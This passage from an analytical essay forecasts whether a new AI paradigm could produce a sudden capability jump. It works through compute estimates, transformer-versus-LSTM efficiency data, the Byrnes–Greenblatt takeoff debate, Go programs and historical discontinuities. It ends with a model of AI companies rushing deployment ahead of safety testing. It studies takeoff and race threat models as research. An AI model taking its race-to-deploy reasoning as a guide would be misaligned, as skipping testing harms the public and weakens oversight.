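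A rough calculation gives a similar number. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. So in the time it took to train a model, the same cluster could generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. If training took three months and used 15 trillion tokens, the cluster could then generate about 500 billion tokens a day. The real number would be lower, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training.

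Chan and colleagues calculated their figure of 20 million automated researchers by dividing the 10¹³ tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 tokens that a model uses on a day's research. By the same conversion, the single cluster in the previous example could do the work of about a million researchers.

The 500,000-token figure comes from a test in which models worked on AI research tasks for up to eight hours. It measures only how much the models wrote, so a model that generates that many tokens on a task hasn't necessarily done as much work as a good researcher does in a day.

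If an expert-level system needed 100 times as much compute per token as today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of only 200,000 researchers. That figure assumes the use of all the compute that now serves customers. If 90% of that compute kept serving customers, the rest could run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers. That is still more than the thousands of researchers who work at the leading companies, but it is a thousandth of the original estimate. The number could rise fairly quickly, because the price of running an LLM at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this fall.

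The test used LLMs, and a new paradigm might need a very different amount of compute to run, even if it needs little to train. If it cut the compute needed for training a hundredfold but multiplied the compute needed for each hour of work by 100, its developer would have a much more capable AI but could run only 1% as many copies.

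## How large the gain from a new paradigm could be

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best-measured case of one learning method for language replacing another. At the model sizes of 2017, the transformer needed very roughly 77 times less compute than the LSTM, and that factor has probably grown into the thousands since. Because ordinary progress is already very fast, a gain like that today would be worth only about one to five years of it.

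### The transformer against the LSTM

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later ones, presumably because an LSTM's compressed memory loses details that a transformer can still look up.

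Models with equal numbers of parameters can take very different amounts of compute to train, so this comparison doesn't give an efficiency gain. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for each design. They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts new text, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. The best results at each level of compute, C, followed two curves:

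LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an excess loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. The figure of 77 for 2017 is an extrapolation.

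An earlier statistical study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild that total from individual improvements. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, they reached 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |

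The factors multiply, so their shares only make sense on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold gain and 59% of the original 22,000-fold gain. Most of the other changes, such as better ways to normalise signals inside the network, gave less than a twofold gain each. Their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate effects.

The LSTM runs used at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation heroic. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485, and if it were a quarter larger, the total would rise to 35,860. The factor for mixture-of-experts is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assume it is 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of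 Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that put it at 7 and at 20, which would reduce the transformer's share.

The size of the gap also depends on which LSTM is compared with the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM is competitive with transformers and takes relatively less compute to train as passages get longer. So part of the gap comes from weaknesses that researchers later fixed. But the gap could have been bigger with longer passages, because the Gundlach experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that old LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

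### A gain that grows with scale

An advantage that grows with compute is easy to miss in small tests, especially if the new method is poorly tuned. Suppose the first transformer had been so badly tuned that it wasted 95% of its compute. Its real advantage over the LSTM in the small experiments was about eightfold, so it would have needed two and a half times as much compute as the LSTM, and most people would have dropped it. At 2017 sizes, it would have been almost four times as compute-efficient as the LSTM, even with the bad tuning.

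Forethought makes the same point by imagining a world where nobody had found the transformer by 2026. Even an awful version might then outperform the LSTM by a factor of 100, while a good one would do so by a factor of 1,000. Bigger clusters make such methods easier to notice. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might perform worse than today's in small models but better in large ones.

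Small experiments have misled AI researchers before. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into bigger models and much less into more text. Following this advice wasted almost no compute within the range they had tested. The waste grew in larger models, and researchers corrected the advice only in 2022, with the Chinchilla rule. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took so long partly because the error was harmless until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolations from very small models do work, and that more research might improve them.

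Scale dependence also means that the size of the gain depends on which model is being matched. According to the fitted curves, a modern transformer needs about 370 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. But an LSTM would need about 3,600 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The larger number is the relevant one for a jump, because a company with a better method would use it to train a better model rather than to reproduce its old one with less compute.

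That number keeps growing with the size of the cluster. If the same curves held up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the training run in the earlier scale-up example, an LSTM would need around 200,000 times as much compute as a transformer. This estimate extrapolates from experiments on tiny models across nearly ten orders of magnitude, and changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction changes it to about 8,000 or to more than 10 million. Still, it gives an idea of how much a second improvement of the same kind might gain on 2026 hardware. The transformer's early users gained much less because they had much less compute.

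### Converting the gain into years

To see how big a jump this would be, compare it with the progress that would have happened anyway. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and

years of progress = ln(gain) / ln(30)

With threefold efficiency growth, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which matches Greenblatt's estimate for a recent year.

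| Gain | Years at 30-fold growth | Years at 15-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 77 (transformer over LSTM in 2017) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 200,000 (the same lead, extrapolated to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The number of years depends on the logarithm of the gain, so even a huge uncertainty about the gain leaves only a modest uncertainty about the years. At 30-fold growth per year, gains from 8,000-fold to 10-million-fold are equivalent to 2.6 to 4.7 years of growth.

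These figures are lower than a comparison with algorithmic progress alone would give. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a hundredfold gain equals more than four years of algorithmic progress. But companies would also have bought more hardware in those years, so the gain advances capability by only 1.7 years. A three-year jump requires a gain of about 3,400-fold at the slower rate and 27,000-fold at the faster one.

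The rate of efficiency growth is the least certain part of the conversion. The estimates that Epoch AI collected have error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The writer's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold, though he says his guess might change from day to day. If compute also grows fivefold a year, that interval makes a hundredfold gain equal to between ten months and two years of progress, and a thousandfold gain equal to between 15 months and three years.

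Byrnes thinks the usual estimates are misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the rest to better data and to software that makes fuller use of particular chips. He says he isn't an expert on LLM training. If only the 30% counts, effective compute grows 6.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain equals 3.7 years of growth.

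Better data should probably count as progress, because it makes models more capable. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it explains most of the measured gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the models and training text of 2019 with those of 2025, but they warn that it would be naive to conclude from their results that the work on models hardly mattered. If a new paradigm couldn't use the same carefully filtered text, it would have to beat LLMs without the benefit of years of work on their data.

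The usual estimates of efficiency growth may also count the gain from the transformer more than once. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all built in the same way. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. So a company that kept the LSTM as its baseline could report steady algorithmic progress by buying more chips and training larger models, without any new algorithmic ideas. To the extent that past estimates contain this effect, they overstate progress at a fixed scale.

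### Human-level AI on a gaming GPU

Byrnes expects a far larger gain than any in the table. He guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU could train his brain-like AI from scratch and run it at human level and human speed. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022. Based on an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, that would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 took.

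Byrnes's numbers are only roughly consistent. A gaming GPU that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than six years to perform 2 × 10²² operations. He expects that researchers would actually use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks, which is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 4,000 times less than GPT-4's training compute.

If he is right, the gain over LLMs is at least 25,000-fold, since companies can already spend 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on an LLM without getting what he means by human-level AI. By the same conversion, that is worth three to four years of progress. The 25,000-fold figure is a minimum because he believes no amount of compute would get an LLM to that level. A company that used its whole cluster for the new method, instead of ten chips, would go far beyond human level.

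The estimate rests mostly on his views about which computations the brain does and how, and he presents it as a guess. His figure of 2 × 10²² operations averages about 3 × 10¹³ a second over the first 20 years of life. The brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells). If each did one useful operation a second, the total by age 20 would be about 6 × 10²², or three times his figure, and if each did a hundred, it would be 300 times. Nobody knows which is closer, because we don't know how much of what a synapse does matters for learning.

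Memory is a harder constraint. A gaming GPU can hold something like 10¹⁰ numbers, or about one for every 10,000 synapses in the brain. The claim requires that most of those synapses are redundant, or that a program could store the same knowledge much more compactly. Either could be true, since biology has to work with slow and noisy parts, but either is a large assumption about an algorithm that nobody has found.

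Greenblatt objects that the first working version would probably be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps 1,000 times less. Multiplying Byrnes's figure by 1,000 gives a training requirement of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4's. The 200,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could train this version in about three days, but a hobbyist would not have enough compute to train it. Greenblatt also thinks closing the remaining efficiency gap with the brain would take a good deal of further research.

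Byrnes replies that when people work on a machine-learning method, they quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows. His main evidence from LLMs is his estimate that their efficiency has improved less than tenfold since 2018, though he doesn't consider this evidence very strong. If the new paradigm followed the same pattern, its first serious version might need 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still less than GPT-3 took. But LLM researchers started from the transformer, which was already a good design in 2017. Earlier, decades passed between the first multi-layer neural networks and anything commercially important, which suggests much slower progress.

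The specific number is weakly supported, but the case that a new paradigm could be much more efficient is stronger. People learn from far less text than LLMs do, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. A method that captured a small part of that advantage could easily yield a 100-fold gain.

### When effective compute doesn't become capability

At 2026 scale, a hundredfold gain would mean matching an LLM trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Such an LLM couldn't be built, because under the Chinchilla rule it would need about 410 trillion tokens of text, more than ten times LeCun's estimate of everything publicly available. So the comparison relies on a part of the scaling curve that nobody could ever test. If LLMs would in practice run out of useful text and level off, matching one trained with 100 times more compute is a smaller achievement than it sounds.

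Many skills also require practice that written text doesn't provide. A brilliant student still has to see patients before becoming a good doctor, and AI companies have few records of people doing most jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. A method that learned from a handful of examples would still need some records, and somebody would have to let it try the job.

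Diminishing returns matter less than they first appear to, because small improvements in loss have gone along with large improvements in what models can do. On the transformer's fitted curve, 100 times more compute cuts the excess loss, the part not due to the unpredictability of the text, by about 35%. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the remaining loss is that unpredictability, so the total would fall by less than 5%. Yet by the relation Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a hundredfold gain adds about 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost twice the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The conversion into years already allows for diminishing returns, because ordinary progress is subject to them too. It would overstate the gain only if the new method's returns fell off faster than those of LLMs.

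The measured gains also cover only one stage of training, because the experiments with LSTMs and transformers tested how well models predict text, not how well they perform after reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used to train models to predict text, though reasoning models need much more compute to run. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works better in bigger models, but knows of no study that measures how its benefit changes with compute. A new architecture that learned to predict text with 100 times less compute might be no easier to train with reinforcement learning.

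Effective compute can miss a gain as well as exaggerate one. Byrnes gives the example of children who grow up without exposure to any grammatical language, who can create a new one among themselves, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He predicts that an LLM trained on data without grammatical language would never do this, however large it was. A new method that could do it might still be no better on a standard test of text prediction than an LLM trained with the same compute, so its measured gain would be a factor of 1, meaning no gain.

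## Whether the gain would come suddenly or in steps

A gain worth several years of progress causes a capability jump only if most of it arrives at once. Byrnes expects it to, because he thinks a new paradigm will look unimpressive until its developers have almost finished it. Greenblatt and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expect weaker versions of the paradigm to come first and do useful work. Alexander expects AI companies to turn to a new paradigm only when LLMs stall, after which progress would resume at the old rate.

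### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

LLMs learn mostly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early. Byrnes thinks it also leaves them without a clear way to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would start with almost no knowledge and have to work things out for itself. Until it was good at that, LLMs would do everything better, so it would attract little money or attention. Byrnes compares this early stage to probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI that most of the field ignores, though it has keen supporters and a few commercial uses.

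The system would start to matter when it did valuable intellectual work that LLMs can't do. Byrnes argues that such work would already require language, reasoning and the ability to master unfamiliar subjects. He can't think of an obstacle that would stop a system with these abilities from becoming superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. The system's developers could enlarge it, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

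He guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a forecast built around LLMs, which puts the figure at millions of person-years. Even 10,000 researchers would need centuries to do that much work, so the forecast depends on AI systems doing most of the research.

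Byrnes expects the new paradigm to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years. Zero is possible because a single training run, which he thinks would last a couple of weeks, could take it from one to the other.

AI doesn't have to improve itself for any of this to happen. Byrnes explains why with a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = research effort / difficulty of further improvement

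In the growth model of Chan and colleagues, progress explodes because automated researchers vastly increase the research effort. Byrnes instead expects the research to become easier once somebody has the right algorithm. AI systems would then speed it up further, but he thinks the decisive change would already have happened.

Byrnes's estimate depends on nearly all the hard work coming before the first impressive version, and a reader asked him why a lot of work couldn't come afterwards too. Greenblatt points out that the core of a modern LLM would fit into a 30-page guide, yet developing it took many years of research, much of it after GPT-3, when LLMs were already impressive. Byrnes argues that LLMs are a special case, because imitation made them impressive long before they were complete.

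### Why weaker versions might come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) On this argument, somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, and the slightly worse AI will already transform the economy. Christiano therefore predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

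One reader of Byrnes's argument supported Christiano's side by arguing that natural selection works by small changes, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Another reader replied that people developed the steam engine step by step, but somebody who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. The reply seems right about copying the brain piece by piece, but less so about researchers who test each idea on its own merits.

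Greenblatt's more specific objection is that developers would combine an early, weak version of the new paradigm with LLMs. Even if human brains learn mostly without imitation, an artificial version would probably do better if it were also trained on the best human data with 10²⁶ FLOP. The new paradigm would then become useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and would blend into the existing trend.

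Byrnes thinks the mixture would make the system worse. He imagines a woman with a module in her brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard other people say in the same situation. If somebody says something she doesn't understand, she should ask what it means, and the module would only get in the way. He accepts that learning to predict what others would say is helpful, but considers this a different process. He also doubts that developers could add parts of a brain-like system to LLMs, because in his view the essential part is the cortex and developers already know about the others.

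Greenblatt replies that LLMs don't just repeat what they were trained on, since training on random computer code makes them better at many other things. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the process is called imitation or prediction, because progress through the human range will be more gradual if human data helps at all. In practice, developers would try many ways of using human data, and only one would have to work.

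Byrnes also expects the first useful version to need a lot of compute. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He expects developers to make the algorithm efficient while it is still obscure, because nobody would run a year-long training job when a few months of work could shorten it drastically.

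Byrnes thinks the main weakness in the case for steps is that something would have to hold the new paradigm back for years after it becomes impressive, and he can't see what would. Greenblatt points to the gap in efficiency, perhaps 1,000-fold, between the first version and the brain. Byrnes thinks the gap would close quickly, because once researchers understood the brain in outline, they could look up the details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. Greenblatt finds this possible but unlikely, especially before AI systems can do the research.

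Greenblatt estimates that takeoff would last about six months to a few years, depending on the starting point, with some chance that it would last a decade. This overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years. They disagree more about how much useful AI of the new kind would exist beforehand.

### What happened in Go

Both men appeal to the board game Go, in which AI went from amateur level to far beyond the best players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero is Byrnes's favourite comparison for a system that learns without imitation.

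Greenblatt estimates that the program rose from about 2,400 to 4,000 on the Elo scale between hours 15 and 40 of training. That would take it from roughly the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. A player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games, and one 1,600 points ahead wins about 9,999 in 10,000.

Greenblatt read these figures off a graph, and the text of the paper gives neither. It does state that after 36 hours AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, so 4,000 at hour 40 is plausible. The text has no similar check on the 2,400. Silver and colleagues also warn that ratings from games between versions of the same program are too high, and they included matches against humans to correct for this.

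In that training run, the program crossed the top of the human range in about a day, but developing such a program took much longer. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates better-than-beginner programs to before 1987 and superhuman ones to 2017, a gap of over 30 years.

Byrnes can reasonably reply that most of those years were spent on other methods. He compares today's LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt notes that this comparison implies LLMs would already do a large share of human work before the new paradigm overtook people, and that overtaking them would take a year or two and vast computing resources. That scenario is very different from one in which a small team surprises everyone using only a few chips.

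The history of self-play is better evidence for Byrnes. Silver and colleagues mention two earlier programs, NeuroGo (1996) and RLGO, that learned Go largely by playing themselves and reached only a weak amateur level. The approach looked unimpressive for about two decades, until Silver and colleagues used it to build the strongest Go player. Their program also had much better neural networks, search and hardware, so one missing idea doesn't explain its success.

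DeepMind's own series of programs supports Greenblatt:

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Used human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | yes |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day training run) | October 2017 | 5,185 | no |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 nine months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. A hybrid of imitation and self-play therefore passed the human range first, as Greenblatt would expect, and dropping the human data added only 327 Elo points. Even so, the hybrids took just 15 months to go from beating the European champion to that 60–0 record.

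AlphaGo Zero was well ahead of the earlier trend, which Christiano put at about 200 Elo points a year in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. It was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put the program 11 years ahead of schedule. (DeepMind (2017) shows an older program, Crazy Stone, at about 1,900, which fits his figure.) Some of the lead came from better hardware and inflated ratings, and Christiano's best guess was that the program was ten years ahead.

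Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted a sudden takeoff, suspected that somebody had picked a measure that made the earlier trend look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The old data are also poor. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that one event in 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors a year later.

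Christiano thinks Go programs improved suddenly because hardly anyone had invested in them before DeepMind did. He expects fewer surprises in a large industry. But the search for a replacement for LLMs gets little of the AI industry's money, so it may be more like Go research in 2014.

### How far more compute would carry the first version

The first strong self-play programs took a lot of compute to train. Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that one full training run of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, used thousands of Google's AI chips for several days. According to a guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast, by 2020 a program called KataGo had cut the compute needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that the version needing less compute comes later. But the version needing more compute was already superhuman,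 so the high compute requirement didn't make the rise in ability gradual.

The gain would come in steps only if developers ran out of compute partway. Greenblatt estimates from the Go results that ten times more compute raised a program's ability by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI systems that match top human experts in general, he expects a much smaller gain of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, the figure he gives in his Redwood Research essay.

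These rates lead to very different outcomes on existing hardware. Suppose the first system to match top experts needs 1,000 times Byrnes's estimate, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company in the earlier scale-up example could put 25 times as much compute into its next training run and finish in 72 days.

| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Gain from 25 times more compute |
|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations (Greenblatt's general guess) | 1.7 |
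| 2 standard deviations (low end for Go) | 2.8 |
| 4 standard deviations (high end for Go) | 5.6 |

Greenblatt counts three standard deviations above the best human as strongly superhuman. At Go's rates, the company could get close to that level or well past it in under three months without improving the algorithm. At his general rate, it would get about halfway and need more research. Greenblatt accepts that scaling could be "pretty fast" if the data centres built for LLMs are available.

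Go probably overstates the return. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves and always find out who had won. Few jobs can be simulated and scored so reliably. Greenblatt also warns that progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast, and AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same skill levels in its larger, 40-day run than in its smaller one.

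### How often other technologies have jumped

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated, in part, whether AI will develop like a single invention or like an industry. Yudkowsky argued that having 95% of the technology for an artificial self-replicating organism might not produce even 10% of the organism's impact. Christiano answered that inventions usually start out weak and become important only as an industry improves them. He asked for examples of sudden impact other than nuclear weapons, and pointed out that even nuclear weapons took years and tens of billions of dollars.

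AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such examples. It collected historical data on 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs, and measured how far each new record ran ahead of the earlier trend. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, which counted as a jump of 95 years. The investigation called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if it clearly broke with the past trend.

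They found that ten events had caused large, robust jumps, and that 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one. Twenty trends (53%) had some jump of ten years or more. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight, though not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. The two AI cases showed no jump of more than ten years. They were the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012.

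These percentages are too high for technology in general, because the researchers searched specifically for jumps. They started from about ninety suggestions of possible cases, many from people answering questions on social media (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an online post, reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and includes a guess that about four, or 8%, would count as large and robust.

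The kind of measure also matters. Large jumps occurred in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends in how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton one worker could process. AI ability is more like the second kind, which favours Christiano's view, but six trends is a very small sample.

A more basic problem is that the study's ten-year threshold for even a moderate jump is too high to be useful here. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of nearly 600 billion. A new paradigm that gave a 200,000-fold gain would be worth only 4.5 years and so wouldn't count, though it could take governments by surprise. The chess and AlexNet results are also compatible with jumps of a few years. The study therefore gives almost no reason to doubt that AI could jump three years ahead, though it does give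 good reason to doubt a jump of a century.

### If companies switch only when LLMs stall

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that each new AI paradigm let scaling continue after the previous one stopped turning extra compute into results efficiently. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know about. He then expects one of those alternatives to work, and progress to continue from the same point at the same rate.

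If many alternatives to LLMs are slowly improving, the first to overtake them will probably do so by a small margin. But this requires someone to be testing the alternatives at full scale all along. If companies ignore them until LLMs stall, the margin at the first serious test could be huge. For example, a company that first tried the transformer on a 2026 cluster might find the extrapolated gain of about 200,000-fold over the LSTM. So if companies wait, as Alexander claims they will, the smooth continuation he also claims is less likely.

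The expectation that the rate of progress will stay the same is also doubtful. Alexander himself says that AI systems will speed up research and that the hardware for a new paradigm is already in place. AI Impacts found several cases in which a new technology changed the pace of progress. After a new family of superconductors appeared in 1987, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Airspeed records rose by 16 mph a year before a 1956 flight and by 129 mph a year afterwards.

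Automated researchers could also end the wait. A company that set aside 1% of the 200,000-chip cluster could run about 25 tests a year at 10²⁴ FLOP, or 250 at 10²³ FLOP, without putting its LLM business at risk. AI systems could write the code and study the results while the human staff kept working on LLMs.

If a new method's advantage showed up in these tests, the company would find it before LLMs stalled. The first version would probably be clumsy, so the gains would arrive in steps, and progress might speed up. If the advantage appeared only in much larger models, the tests would not reveal it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that some of the biggest known improvements, of 10 to 50 times or more, are available only to those with large compute budgets. Such a method could still go unused until LLMs stalled and then cause a jump. The tests would therefore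 rule out many sudden jumps, but some of the largest would remain possible.

### Observations that would separate the three views

Some early evidence would count for or against each view:

| Observation | Byrnes (sudden) | Christiano and Greenblatt (steps) | Alexander (same rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method does valuable work that LLMs can't, but hundreds of person-years later is still far from superintelligence | against | for | little effect |
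| Hybrids of LLMs and the new method beat both | against | for | little effect |
| The first impressive results need only a handful of chips | for | against | little effect |
| Companies move much of their compute to a new method while LLMs are still improving | little effect | little effect | against |
| Broad measures of AI ability keep rising at the old rate after the switch | against | little effect | for |

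Success in robotics alone wouldn't count against Byrnes, because he allows that an early version of the new paradigm might be profitable there.

Useful but limited systems could disprove Byrnes's view years before superintelligence. If he is right, there may be nothing to see beforehand except small models in obscure papers, and people would see those even if no new paradigm were coming. The best available check is to measure how quickly those small models improve with scale.

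## Why AI companies might put fast deployment ahead of public trust

The last premise of the argument is that after a capability jump, AI companies would care more about being first than about being trusted. In economic models of AI races, companies cut corners when a rival might overtake them, but a company with a large lead has good reason to be careful. The companies' record is mixed, and none has yet had to respond to a jump equal to several years of progress.

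### What trust buys

Trust brings in customers. A bank that lets an AI system handle payments must rely largely on what the developer says about the system's safety, because the bank can't examine the model itself.

Trust also helps a company keep its researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly backed him but said he believed the company was trying its best.

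The third benefit is lenient regulation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* explains that outside safety testing depends on companies volunteering their unreleased models, and companies have an interest in keeping it voluntary. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat bills that would require third-party audits. A serious accident would make such bills much harder to stop.

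While progress is steady, a company can protect public trust without falling far behind its rivals. Suppose it tests a new model for two months before releasing it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a rival gains a factor of about 1.6 in that time. By the relation between compute and capability that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, that is worth about three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and few customers would switch for three points. A hundredfold gain in effective compute from a new paradigm would be worth about 30 points. A company that was still testing when a rival released a model 30 points better could lose many more customers.

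Staged release, in which a few users get a model before everyone else, can also be in a laboratory's own interest. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that decides when computer defenders and attackers each get a new AI model. Releasing it to both at once leaves the defenders no better off, because their security depends on the gap between the two sides. Giving it to the defenders first reduces attacks and is the laboratory's best choice across the range of assumptions tried. The paper's estimates of AI capability came from a panel of LLMs, so the numbers deserve little weight, but the reasoning about the gap doesn't depend on them.

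The main argument that a jump would change this is more than a decade old. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that the first true AI will be extremely powerful, which gives every team a reason to finish first, even if that means taking less care over safety. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add that a company with better internal models will make faster progress on the next ones, so an early lead could keep growing. A jump would strengthen both arguments.

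Armstrong and colleagues were writing about safety precautions, though, and their model has no customers or regulators. Applying the model to public trust requires assuming that losing the race would hurt a company more than losing the public's confidence.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company has trained a much better AI and can either deploy it now or test it first. If it tests, there is a chance q that a rival ships first, which would cost the company V, the value of being first. If it deploys now, it adds Δp to the chance of a serious failure, which would cost it T in lost customers, departing staff, fines and new regulation. It does better to deploy now if

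qV > ΔpT

With q = 0.2 and Δp = 0.1, the choice depends on V and T:

| Value of being first (V) | Cost of a failure (T) | Expected loss from testing (qV) | Expected loss from deploying now (ΔpT) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2 | 5 | test |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 5 | deploy |
| 100 | 500 | 20 | 50 | test |

The company rushes if V/T is greater than Δp/q, which is 0.5 here. A jump would raise V, because the winner would get a much better product and perhaps a lasting lead. It would also raise T, because a more capable system can do more damage. The premise therefore depends on V rising faster than T.

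AI companies might put fast deployment ahead of public trust partly because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a failure would do 500 units of damage, but the company would go bankrupt after losing 100. If the chance of failure is 10%, the company's expected loss is 10 from deploying now and 20 from testing, so it deploys.

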